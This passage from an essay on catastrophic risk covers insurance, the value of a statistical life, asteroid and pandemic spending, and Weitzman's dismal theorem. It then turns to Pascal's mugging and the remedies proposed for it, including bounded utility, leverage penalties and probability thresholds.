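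The difference affects how much a cautious person should spend. Suppose new wiring would halve the household's 1% risk of fire. The expected loss falls by $450, and with logarithmic utility the work is worth about $1,090 to the household. That is a little under half what it would pay for full insurance, because a family that pays for wiring and has a fire anyway is left even poorer. When a fire is very likely, this effect can make prevention worth less than the expected loss it avoids. Cutting the probability from 90% to 80% lowers the expected loss by $9,000, but the same household should pay only about $2,450, since it will probably need the money after the fire. So risk aversion is not always a reason to spend more on prevention, and an advocate who appeals to it should say how likely the disaster is and how much of the risk the spending would remove.

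Insurance also works best for things that money can replace. Ehrlich and Becker's theory covered goods with a market price, and Cook and Graham extended it to irreplaceable goods, which have no perfect substitute on the market. A payout may help a bereaved family pay its bills, but it can't replace the person who died.

Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to make or receive a payout. The remaining options are to make the catastrophe less likely or to make it survivable, for instance with shelters and stores of food. Both require spending in advance, and a prevention programme that works may look like wasted money afterwards.

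### How governments price a small risk of death

Governments decide how much prevention to buy by putting a price on small changes in the risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. They estimate it mainly from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, but also from surveys and spending on safety equipment.

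A regulator can then compare lives with money. At $10 million a life, a $30 million road barrier expected to prevent five deaths has a benefit of $50 million, which exceeds its cost. If the barrier were expected to prevent only two deaths, its benefit would be $20 million, too little to justify building it. Nobody knows in advance whose lives the barrier will save, and using the $10 million figure doesn't imply that any particular person would accept death for that sum.

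Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, took the value of a statistical life to be of the order of 100 times a person's annual consumption, but described the range of published estimates as disturbingly wide. The figure holds only for small risks. At that rate, removing a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is worth 1% of a year's consumption. Removing a 2% chance would cost two years' consumption, which few people could pay in a year, so the price per unit of risk has to change as the risk grows.

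Valuing each of the 8 billion people alive at $10 million gives a total of $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. No one could pay that much to avoid certain extinction. The figure makes more sense for valuing tiny reductions in risk, so cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth $80 billion. That estimate is generous because it applies an American price to people in countries that could not afford it, but it also leaves out everyone not yet born. Economists have since used the same approach to study AI risk.

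### Asteroids

Asteroid defence resembles ordinary insurance more than any other protection against extinction does, because astronomers can use craters and asteroid counts to estimate the risk. Their rounded estimates follow.

| Diameter of asteroid | Average time between impacts | Chance per century | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1,000 years | 1 in 10 | A city |
| 140 m | 20,000 years | 1 in 200 | A region |
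| 1 km | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | Crop failures worldwide |
| 10 km | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million | Mass extinction |

An asteroid about 10 km across ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. The chance of an impact on that scale this century is about one in a million, while the chance that an asteroid will damage some part of the Earth is moderate. Anyone who cites asteroid defence as insurance against a moderate probability of extinction is confusing these two risks.

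Ordinary arithmetic can justify some spending on the biggest asteroids. If a 10 km impact would kill all 8 billion people, a one in a million chance per century amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, removing the whole risk would be worth $800 million a year. NASA spends at most a few hundred million dollars a year on planetary defence, and that money also protects against smaller impacts, which may matter more. If a 1 km impact killed a quarter of humanity, the expected toll would be 4,000 deaths a year, fifty times that of 10 km impacts.

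These averages describe what we would expect before looking. In 1998 the United States Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across within ten years. The search, called the Spaceguard survey, reached that level about two years late. None of the large asteroids it catalogued is due to hit the Earth in the next century, so the risk to people alive today is well below the long-run average. Astronomers lowered the probability of an impact by finding out where the asteroids were going, without having to move any of them. Neither Pascal nor the mugger's victim can check in this way. By the mid-2020s, however, astronomers had found fewer than half of the near-Earth asteroids between 140 m and 1 km across.

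NASA has also tested whether it could change an asteroid's course. In September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moon about 160 m wide that orbits the asteroid Didymos. The crash cut about half an hour from Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes. The mission cost roughly $325 million. Planners can now use a measured result to estimate the chance that deflecting an asteroid would work, at least for a small one and with years of warning.

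An alert in 2025 showed how quickly evidence can change the estimated probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. Astronomers had discovered an asteroid called 2024 YR4, probably 40 to 90 m wide, in December 2024. By mid-February they put its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%. Within about a week, new observations had cut that to less than 0.01%. The probability rose at first because each observation narrowed the range of possible paths, and the Earth, still inside that range, took up a larger share of it. Once further observations left the Earth outside the range, the probability fell sharply. Waiting a few weeks for better data did almost no harm because the possible impact was more than seven years away.

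### Pandemics

Severe pandemics are far more common than dangerous asteroid impacts. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, and those of 1957 and 1968 each killed a million or more. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Four such pandemics in about a century are too few to estimate their frequency precisely, but enough to show that another is not a remote possibility.

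In 2018 the economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers estimated the expected loss from pandemic influenza at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of world income. Their figure combined lost output with the value of the lives lost, averaged over many quiet years and a few terrible ones. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that Covid-19 would cost the world economy almost $14 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, not counting the value of the lives lost.

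An expert panel set up by the G20 group of large economies recommended in 2021 that governments spend an extra $15 billion a year on international pandemic preparedness. The money would pay for disease surveillance, stronger health systems and the capacity to make vaccines quickly. The programme would break even if it reduced an expected loss of $500 billion a year by 3%. Governments responded with the Pandemic Fund, which opened at the World Bank in 2022 with initial pledges totalling about $1.4 billion.

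The case for spending the $15 billion doesn't depend on a vast future, an infinite loss or even a risk of extinction. Whether the spending would cut losses by 3% is debatable, but the answer depends on the quality of laboratories and the speed of factories. There is much less evidence about the risk of a pandemic that could kill everyone. No disease in recorded history has come close, and past outbreaks are a poor guide to a pathogen that someone might design. A government could accept the ordinary case for preparedness without counting that possibility.

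### Early calculations for extinction

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the American judge Richard Posner applied the same framework to human extinction. He put its cost at $600 trillion, or about $100,000 for each person then alive, which is far below the usual value of a statistical life. One of his examples was a particle accelerator on Long Island, which some people feared might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. If the chance of this was 1 in 10 million a year, the expected cost was $60 million a year, enough to matter in deciding whether the experiments were worthwhile.

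The probability was not based on any record of past accidents. If the true chance was 1 in 10 billion, the expected cost falls to $60,000, which is hardly worth discussing. Posner's calculation still differed usefully from Pascal's mugging, because he fixed the loss first, at a deliberately low figure, so a sceptic who lowered the probability also lowered the expected cost.

Jason Matheny's 2007 article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* considered a $20 billion asteroid defence. He assumed that the chance of an extinction-level impact was one in a million over the next century, that the system would halve it, and that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion. On these assumptions, the future contains 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of human life, and the system saves an expected 8 billion of those years at $2.50 each. Health programmes routinely cost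 thousands of times more per year of life saved.

Nearly all of that result comes from future people. If humanity survived for only another 80 years, the same system would save 400,000 expected years of life, at $50,000 each. Rich countries pay comparable amounts for medical treatment, and many people would still approve the system. Matheny's assumptions about asteroids are therefore close to those of ordinary insurance. The system looks like an extraordinary bargain because he also assumes a long future, which cuts the cost per year of life by a factor of 20,000.

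### The dismal theorem

Posner and Matheny each multiplied one probability by one loss. But disasters vary in size, and Weitzman added up the losses from all of them, weighted by their probabilities, including disasters far worse than any we have experienced. He used climate change as his example and called his result the dismal theorem.

Larger disasters are usually less probable, so whether the total expected loss is finite depends on how fast the probability falls as the damage grows. Suppose each step up in severity multiplies the loss by ten. If it also divides the probability by a hundred, each step adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total approaches a finite limit. If it only halves the probability, each step adds five times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

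A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, illustrates the difference with two distributions for global warming. Both give about a 10% chance of warming by at least 4.5°C, but they give different probabilities for greater warming.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail (exponential) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
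|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

We cannot determine from data which of these curves is right, because they differ mainly in a region that nobody has observed. Weitzman argued that our uncertainty about the curve makes the tail fatter. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, but we have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. A forecast that accounts for this uncertainty averages over all the widths that remain possible, including some very large ones, and the average has a fat tail. More observations make that tail thinner, but no finite number turns the average back into a bell curve.

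For the other half of the theorem, Weitzman used a common family of utility functions in which the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Worse disasters are less likely, but their probability falls too slowly to offset that rise. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption in the future is therefore infinite, which seems to imply that we should give up almost everything today to protect the future. This is the same result as in the bottom row of Bernoulli's table, but here it follows from an ordinary statistical forecast and an ordinary attitude to risk, without anyone assigning total ruin a particular probability.

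Weitzman thought the theorem showed that the usual cost-benefit analysis of climate change was unreliable, because analysts cut off the tail at some convenient point and their results depended on where they cut it. He did not recommend spending everything. To argue that the danger was real, he combined 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, added a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils, and guessed that a doubling of greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of causing more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

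The theorem does not make every imaginable disaster equally urgent. Weitzman listed about half a dozen besides global warming whose worst cases might be comparable, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". He thought the risk of an asteroid impact could be estimated fairly well from orbits and past collisions. He was also less worried about genetically modified crops, because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes in the wild. Human-caused warming had no comparable history. We can therefore roughly compare other risks by asking how much we know, from data or theory, that would limit the worst case. We can't use this test to determine how likely the worst case is, and Weitzman admitted that his ranking was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

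### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of the economic modelling of climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which are not met in a wide range of uncertain situations. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), contains an example that shows the connection with Pascal. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and we could deflect it for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's kind of utility function, we should pay whether the probability of impact is 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Nordhaus considered this unrealistic because societies tolerate a tiny risk of total ruin if removing it would be ruinously expensive. He proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

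Nordhaus also questioned the fat tail, arguing that physics or past climates might set an upper limit on warming. He used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. He objected that Weitzman had averaged the extreme estimates from different studies instead of combining the underlying evidence. If one team has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their margins of error gives far too wide a range, because the larger sample should get almost all the weight. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) answers that the climate studies used different models and methods, so they were not simply larger and smaller samples of the same thing. Weitzman added that he would find the chance of extreme warming disturbing even if it was really 2% instead of 5%. Later research has favoured lower numbers.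 In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by between 2 and 5°C, though that range leaves out some of the slow releases of gas that worried Weitzman.

Nordhaus then looked for the fat tail in economic history by examining falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of the worst falls came from wars and collapsing commodity prices. He concluded that the expected loss would be infinite only for people with a risk aversion of about 4 or more, on a scale where Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function corresponds to 1. He thought that level was higher than economists normally observe.

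This evidence is weaker than it looks. For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus's own estimate of the tail implies a threshold of about 3.4, and Pindyck gives the range in the literature as 1.5 to 4. More importantly, each of those countries collapsed while most of the world did not, so survivors could trade, emigrate or receive aid. The record includes no global disaster, and it could not include human extinction because nobody would have been left to record it.

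Nordhaus's point about policy seems stronger. The theorem describes how bad the future might be, but not how anyone's choices would affect it. Suppose the worst asteroids are too large for any spacecraft to deflect. Their expected damage might be unlimited, but that would give us no reason to prefer one defence budget to another. An infinite expected loss therefore doesn't justify spending until someone shows that the spending would reduce it.

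### Where to put the limit

The simplest way to remove the infinity is to cap the value of an extra unit of consumption, much as philosophers have capped utility to answer Pascal's mugger. Pindyck tried this with his two warming distributions by assuming that the value of extra consumption stops rising once warming reaches a certain temperature. The expected value is then finite for both distributions. With some caps, the thin-tailed distribution gives a stronger case for cutting emissions because it assigns more probability to moderately severe warming.

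The result still depends on where the ceiling on warming is set. In Pindyck's model, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1 if there is no warming. With a ceiling of 10°C, its expected value is about 13 under both the thin-tailed and the fat-tailed distribution. With a ceiling of 20°C, the thin-tailed figure is still 13, but the fat-tailed figure rises to 21. With an absurd ceiling of 100°C, the fat-tailed figure reaches 63. Pindyck was right that a ceiling removes the infinity, but Weitzman was also right, in his reply to Nordhaus, that any finite number put in its place will be uncomfortably large and will depend on obscure details of how the analyst chose to limit the tail.

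His original article shows the same problem with a parameter based on the value of a statistical life. For one person, as we saw, that value is about 100 times annual consumption. Weitzman suggested that the value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, would be much higher, and he used 1,000 as an example. With a risk aversion of 2, his equations lead to a simple formula for the share of consumption that society should be willing to give up to remove a risk of final catastrophe:

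share = *qλ* / (1 + *qλ*)

Here *q* is the probability of the catastrophe and *λ* is the parameter for the value of civilisation. If *q* is 0.5% and *λ* is 1,000, then *qλ* is 5 and the share is five sixths, or 83%, the figure Weitzman gives. The thousandfold cut that separated insurance from mugging can also be applied here.

| Probability of catastrophe | Value of *λ* | Share of consumption worth giving up |
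|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 83% |
| 0.0005% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.0005% | 1,000,000 | 83% |

While *λ* stays fixed, the argument works like insurance, and a lower probability leads to a much smaller payment. If an advocate responds to the lower probability by deciding that civilisation is worth a thousand times more, the payment returns to its original size. The mugger does the same when he raises his promised reward to offset doubts that he will deliver it. Weitzman, by contrast, stated his numbers openly and stood to gain nothing from them. But no wage survey measures the value of civilisation, so any analyst, honest or not, could defend almost any large value of *λ*. The best protection is to choose *λ* before looking at the probability and to use the same value for every catastrophe.

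Weitzman also had a reason for acting early that does not depend on extreme values of *λ*. A government that discovers an asteroid ten years ahead still has time to launch a spacecraft. Carbon dioxide is harder to deal with late, because by his figures about 35% of what we add to the air is still there after a century and about 20% after a thousand years. By the time better evidence arrives, it may be too late to use it. Nordhaus thought that societies could learn and change course, a hope Weitzman called an article of faith. Both positions can be checked against facts about the oceans, the atmosphere and the speed at which economies change. Early action also has irreversible costs, since money sunk into clean energy can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small.

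Nordhaus concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that no universal test determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Pindyck thought much of the argument about tails could be skipped. He argued that we should act if a near-existential threat is "not totally improbable" and we can do something about it, and that the shape of the probability curve beyond that point hardly matters.

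He saw a different difficulty in the number of threats. Suppose there are twelve possible catastrophes, and that society would pay 10% of its income to avoid any one of them if it were the only danger. Paying to avoid all twelve would take 120% of income, which is impossible, even though the case for each may be sound on its own. The amount worth paying to avoid each catastrophe therefore has to fall as the number of dangers grows, and anyone who argues for preventing one needs to compare it with the others that the same money could help prevent.

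## Pascal's mugging and the proposed remedies, since 2007

In Weitzman's theorem, the expected loss grew without limit because the probability of extreme warming fell too slowly. A single spoken sentence can have the same effect in Pascal's mugging. Since Yudkowsky described the case in 2007, philosophers and programmers have proposed at least half a dozen remedies. Most of them justify refusing to pay the mugger, but they also change the advice in cases where the original advice seemed right.

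### A number that fits in a sentence

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that forms its beliefs by a version of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method gives every hypothesis that a computer program could express a starting probability, called a prior, which halves with each extra binary digit in the program. Simple hypotheses therefore start out more probable than complicated ones, and evidence then raises or lowers the probability of each.

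But a short program can describe something enormous. Yudkowsky showed this with the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, in which 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on, with about 7.6 trillion 3s in all. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. If the fourth arrow makes the program ten binary digits longer, the prior falls by a factor of 1,024, while the number of victims rises by a factor that nobody could write out.

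The mugger's claim to magic powers lowers the prior much further, because our world would have to be a simulation and he would have to be in touch with whoever runs it. But that penalty applies only once, however many victims he names. Yudkowsky pictured a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill a Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still leaves an enormous number. A person would dismiss the mugger, but an AI that follows its code would let the tiny probability override everything else. Yudkowsky had no solution, though he said he would rather doubt his understanding of rationality than hand over five dollars.

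In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers his victim, Pascal, a deal that involves no program, threat or special notation. Pascal values every happy day equally, however many he already has, and is not averse to risk. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He gives one chance in a quadrillion that the man has magic powers, and one in 10 quadrillion that he has them and would keep any promise he made. At those odds, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair price for the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected reward is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸, or 100 days, which leaves a surplus of 99 after subtracting the day Pascal gives up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

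If Pascal makes a mistake, he makes it before he multiplies the probability by the payoff. He states a probability that the mugger would keep *any* promise, however extravagant, without yet knowing what the promise is.

### Why the sum may have no answer

The mathematician Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, found that an agent of this kind has trouble even without a mugger. His proof, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), concerns an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis about the result of an action. The probabilities can shrink as the hypotheses become more complicated, but they must stay above some computable minimum.

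All possible programs can be put in a numbered list. Each number *n* then has a record, which is the largest output that any of the first *n* programs produces before stopping. In the long run, this record grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A computer can calculate 1 divided by the minimum probability, so the record exceeds it infinitely often. Each time, de Blanc can construct a hypothesis whose utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1. Because there are infinitely many such hypotheses, the terms of the expected-utility sum do not approach zero, and the sum has no finite value.

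So a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities in this setting only if it is bounded. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. If their utility function is unbounded both above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Such an agent would have no basis for choosing between paying the mugger and refusing him. Hájek found the same problem for anyone who gives positive credence to a heaven of infinite value, but in de Blanc's case it arises even though every reward is finite.

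De Blanc thought the theorem's most questionable assumption was that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, like a parent who cares about seeing a happy child but not about the child. He also suggested that an agent might consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no computer could calculate. He thought the simplest repair was to bound utility.

### Credence that falls as the promise grows

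The philosopher Peter Baumann replied to Bostrom that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promised reward grows. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver a small reward or a huge one, so once Pascal allows that the magic may exist, the size of the reward should hardly affect his trust. A commenter replied that some promises are much more credible than others, so Pascal should not assign them all the same probability. A mugger who promises a card trick, for example, will very probably perform it.

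The commenter is right, but Pascal's credence must also fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows, however large the reward becomes. He needs a reason to believe that it does, other than wanting to keep his money.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue to show how hard it is to find one. Their Pascal announces in advance that his probability of receiving *x* promised days is

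1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

No single promise is then worth even a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that whenever he promises *x* days, his Boss will have 2ˣ colleagues silently promise the same. Pascal does not know which promise is coming, and had supposed that the chance of hearing *x* days was 1 in 2ˣ, a factor that the 2ˣ colleagues cancel exactly. Every very large promise now adds almost a millionth of a day to the expected total, and there are infinitely many such promises, so the total is infinite. Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is so implausible, but it remains infinite.

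He can restore a finite total by putting 2ˣ in the denominator of his formula. But he admits that his only reason to prefer the new formula is that it saves his wallet, and the mugger can always invent a more impressive Boss.

Yudkowsky considered a penalty on hypotheses that require a lot of computing. It would lower the prior of a story about 3↑↑↑↑3 people, but it would also lower the prior of ordinary astronomy. A backdrop painted with tiny lights would take much less computing than real galaxies, and he did not want a rule that made the backdrop more believable.

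The economist Robin Hanson suggested that if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, hardly any of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. The chance that you are one of those few should then fall in proportion to the number of people you would supposedly affect. This reduction is called a leverage penalty. It would need some adapting for Bostrom's version, where all the happy days belong to Pascal himself.

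Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that the leverage penalty would override strong evidence. In his example, a stranger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ people in exchange for five dollars. You give his claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ because of the penalty, and reduce it by another factor of 10²⁰ because magic is implausible. You expect to save 10⁻²⁰ lives, so you refuse. The stranger then splits the sky above the city, which is 10³⁰ times as likely if he has the powers as if he does not. Your probability rises to only 10⁻⁹⁰, so you must remain almost certain that he is a fraud, despite what you have just seen. You must also pay him, because you now expect to save 10⁻⁹⁰ × 10¹⁰⁰ lives, or 10 billion.

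### Correcting the estimate

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should not take estimates of expected value literally. An estimate that a charity does a thousand times as much good as its rivals may contain errors, like any measurement. He argued that people should combine it with what they already know about similar charities, giving less weight to rougher estimates.

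Suppose charities do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If both this prior and the errors in an estimate of one charity's impact follow bell curves, the adjusted figure is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the estimate.

| Claimed good per dollar | Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the claim | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
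| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 1.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1 in a trillion | 1.000001 |

A careful study's figure of 5 units affects an estimate far more than a wild guess of a million. The mugger's claim is a wild guess, since nobody has measured anything, so it should barely affect the victim's estimate, even without a cut-off.

The result depends on thin tails, as the climate calculations did. Suppose instead that charities vary by powers of ten, so the bell curve describes the exponent, with a standard deviation of one. If someone claims 10¹⁰⁰ units per dollar and the error is three powers of ten, the claimed exponent gets a weight of one tenth, and the adjusted figure is around 10¹⁰. The mugger can then do better by exaggerating more. Nothing in the formula requires a larger error for a larger claim, although it seems reasonable to insist that the error on a figure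 like 10¹⁰⁰ must be far more than three powers of ten. Karnofsky's adjustment is good advice for comparing charities, but it defeats the mugger only if the victim has already decided how unreliable such enormous claims are.

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell has explored a related idea, planning for one's own errors. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ from one of 10⁻²⁰, so someone who pays whenever the calculation favours it will pay mostly because of errors in the calculation, and might do better to adopt a rule of refusing. But if paying is right on one occasion in a quadrillion, and the reward is then large enough, the rule of paying still has the higher expected value. Planning for error helps most with frequent decisions with moderate stakes, where the losses from mistakes would exceed the gains from rare successes.

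### A ceiling on utility

A bounded utility function deals with the mugger directly by limiting how much any promise can be worth. Suppose the utility of *x* extra years of happy life is *x* / (*x* + 100). A hundred extra years then have a utility of 1/2, and no number of years has a utility above 1. One happy day is worth about 1/36,500, so a victim should refuse to give up a day for any promise with less than about 1 chance in 36,500 of being kept, however many years the mugger offers. A bounded function also makes de Blanc's sums finite.

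This is plausible for one person's happy days but less so for other people's lives. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded that unbounded utilities are irrational, but a bound rules out the view that an extra happy life always has the same positive value, however many others there are. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that if enough good lives have already existed in remote galaxies, the world's total value is already close to the bound. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then have only trivial value, because of events that nobody on Earth could influence or even detect.

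A ceiling can also encourage long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was secretly terrible. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true, and another would benefit only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, the world is already so near the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing. The bounded theory can therefore recommend the second policy, even though the conspiracy theory is almost certainly false.

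Yudkowsky's mugger makes threats, so stopping him requires a limit on how bad outcomes can be as well as on how good they can be. Beckstead and Thomas find the first limit even harder to accept than the second, since another year of misery doesn't seem less bad because many others came before it. The second limit may also be too high to stop a mugger. If Pascal's utility rose steadily until close to a limit of 10³⁰ happy days, Bostrom's mugger could make the same offer and get the wallet.

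### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of Daniel, proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The French naturalist Buffon later suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk that Buffon observed did not worry such men. In 2019 Bradley Monton, who had earlier defended Pascal's wager against Hájek's coin, revived the idea with a personal threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

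Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times higher than Monton's. Bostrom's Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers at one in a quadrillion, which is above Monton's threshold, and the probability that he has them and would keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, which is below it. By Monton's standard, a slightly more trusting victim would have to take the offer seriously.

The rule's results also depend on how finely one describes outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas consider a 1/2 chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold. Someone who ignored each of them separately would conclude that the ten years were worth nothing. Beckstead and Thomas therefore construct a better version, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at either end, except to break ties,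 if the probability of doing that badly or that well is below the threshold. Dividing the outcomes in the middle more finely then makes no difference.

The improved rule still produces strange choices near its probability threshold. Under it, saving one life with a probability just above the threshold is better than saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a per cent. And if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the rule still favours a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a sufficiently large reward over any certain benefit, provided that utility is unbounded. A mugger can therefore still succeed, but only if his promise is credible enough to exceed the threshold.

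### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's own solution adapts the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. A mysterious stranger enters the alley and points out that another being might reward Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely because he refused the mugger. Pascal had overlooked that possibility, while the mugger had made his own offer vivid. Hiller and Hasan argue that Pascal may ignore a remote possibility once he notices an equal one that favours the opposite choice. On their view, this symmetry lets him ignore the mugger's offer, and the offer's improbability alone would not be enough.

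They do not extend this to ordinary dangers. Suppose the mugger might knock Pascal out at some instant in the next minute. If Pascal divides the minute finely enough, the chance of a blow at any particular instant is as small as he likes. But stepping back lowers the chance at every instant and creates no equal danger. Pascal therefore has a good reason to move away, as he does in the dialogue.

The difficulty is that the balance has to be almost exact. Suppose Pascal's chance of getting 10¹⁸ happy days is 10⁻¹⁶ if he pays and 1% lower if he refuses. The difference of 10⁻¹⁸, multiplied by 10¹⁸ days, is one day, which is what the wallet is worth to him. If the mugger doubles his offer and the two probabilities do not change, Pascal should pay. Hiller and Hasan's stranger concedes that Pascal might have to accept if the totals differed, but says Pascal has no reason to think they do.

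One could argue that paying makes the reward either more or less likely than refusing does. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that paying must help a little, since people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan answer that a being with unlimited powers would be unlikely to beg for a wallet, so the request is evidence that the man has no such powers. They are surely right about most muggers. But this only makes the offer less likely to be genuine, and an expected-value maximiser also needs to know whether bliss is less probable after paying than after refusing. If the possibilities are as evenly matched as Hiller and Hasan believe, Pascal keeps his wallet. He would also keep it if refusing were slightly more likely to bring the reward, but he would then have to worry about which of his other habits might please unknown beings.

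### What the mugger adds

The 2010 LessWrong post suggests that Yudkowsky's version disappears if the victim commits in advance to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. Blackmailers have little reason to threaten people who are known never to pay. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), an AI that wants only paperclips faces a threat to eradicate all paperclips in the universe. Even a probability of 10⁻¹² might make it give in, so it may change its own utility function until giving in is no longer worthwhile.

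Refusing threats is a sensible policy towards anyone who chooses victims by their willingness to pay. It doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a trade instead of making a threat. It also doesn't fully solve Yudkowsky's version for an expected-value maximiser, because there is still a tiny chance that the mugger doesn't care about the victim's policy and will carry out his threat if refused.

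The calculation can go wrong even without a mugger who deserves distrust because he chooses the stakes and has an obvious motive to lie. Another commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a rock that is secretly a superintelligent alien with unknowable demands, and argued that anyone vulnerable to the mugging has "already been mugged" by their own decision theory. A third proposed a reformed mugger who asks for nothing and will grant any amount of utility the victim names. If the victim's credence does not fall fast enough as the request grows, some larger request is always better, so the victim can never settle on one. De Blanc's theorem does not involve a mugger either, and the stranger who asks Balfour for a pint has not made up the stakes.

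An honest speaker can therefore present an argument with the same arithmetic as the mugging, and a speaker who stands to gain can warn of a danger that is quite probable. The speaker's motives affect how strong his word is as evidence, but checking the probability separately can make his word unnecessary.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas replaced the mugger with a devil who tells the truth about the odds. You are dying, and God has given you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years at 0.999², 1,000 years at 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks very favorable. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that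 night.

They prove that every theory of how to value such gambles must accept at least one of three unwelcome results. Under a reckless theory, you should give up any sure good for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough finite one, which is almost exactly what philosophers call fanaticism. Under a timid theory, you should turn down some trade that lowers the probability only slightly, however much it raises the reward. The third option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each trade could then be an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first.

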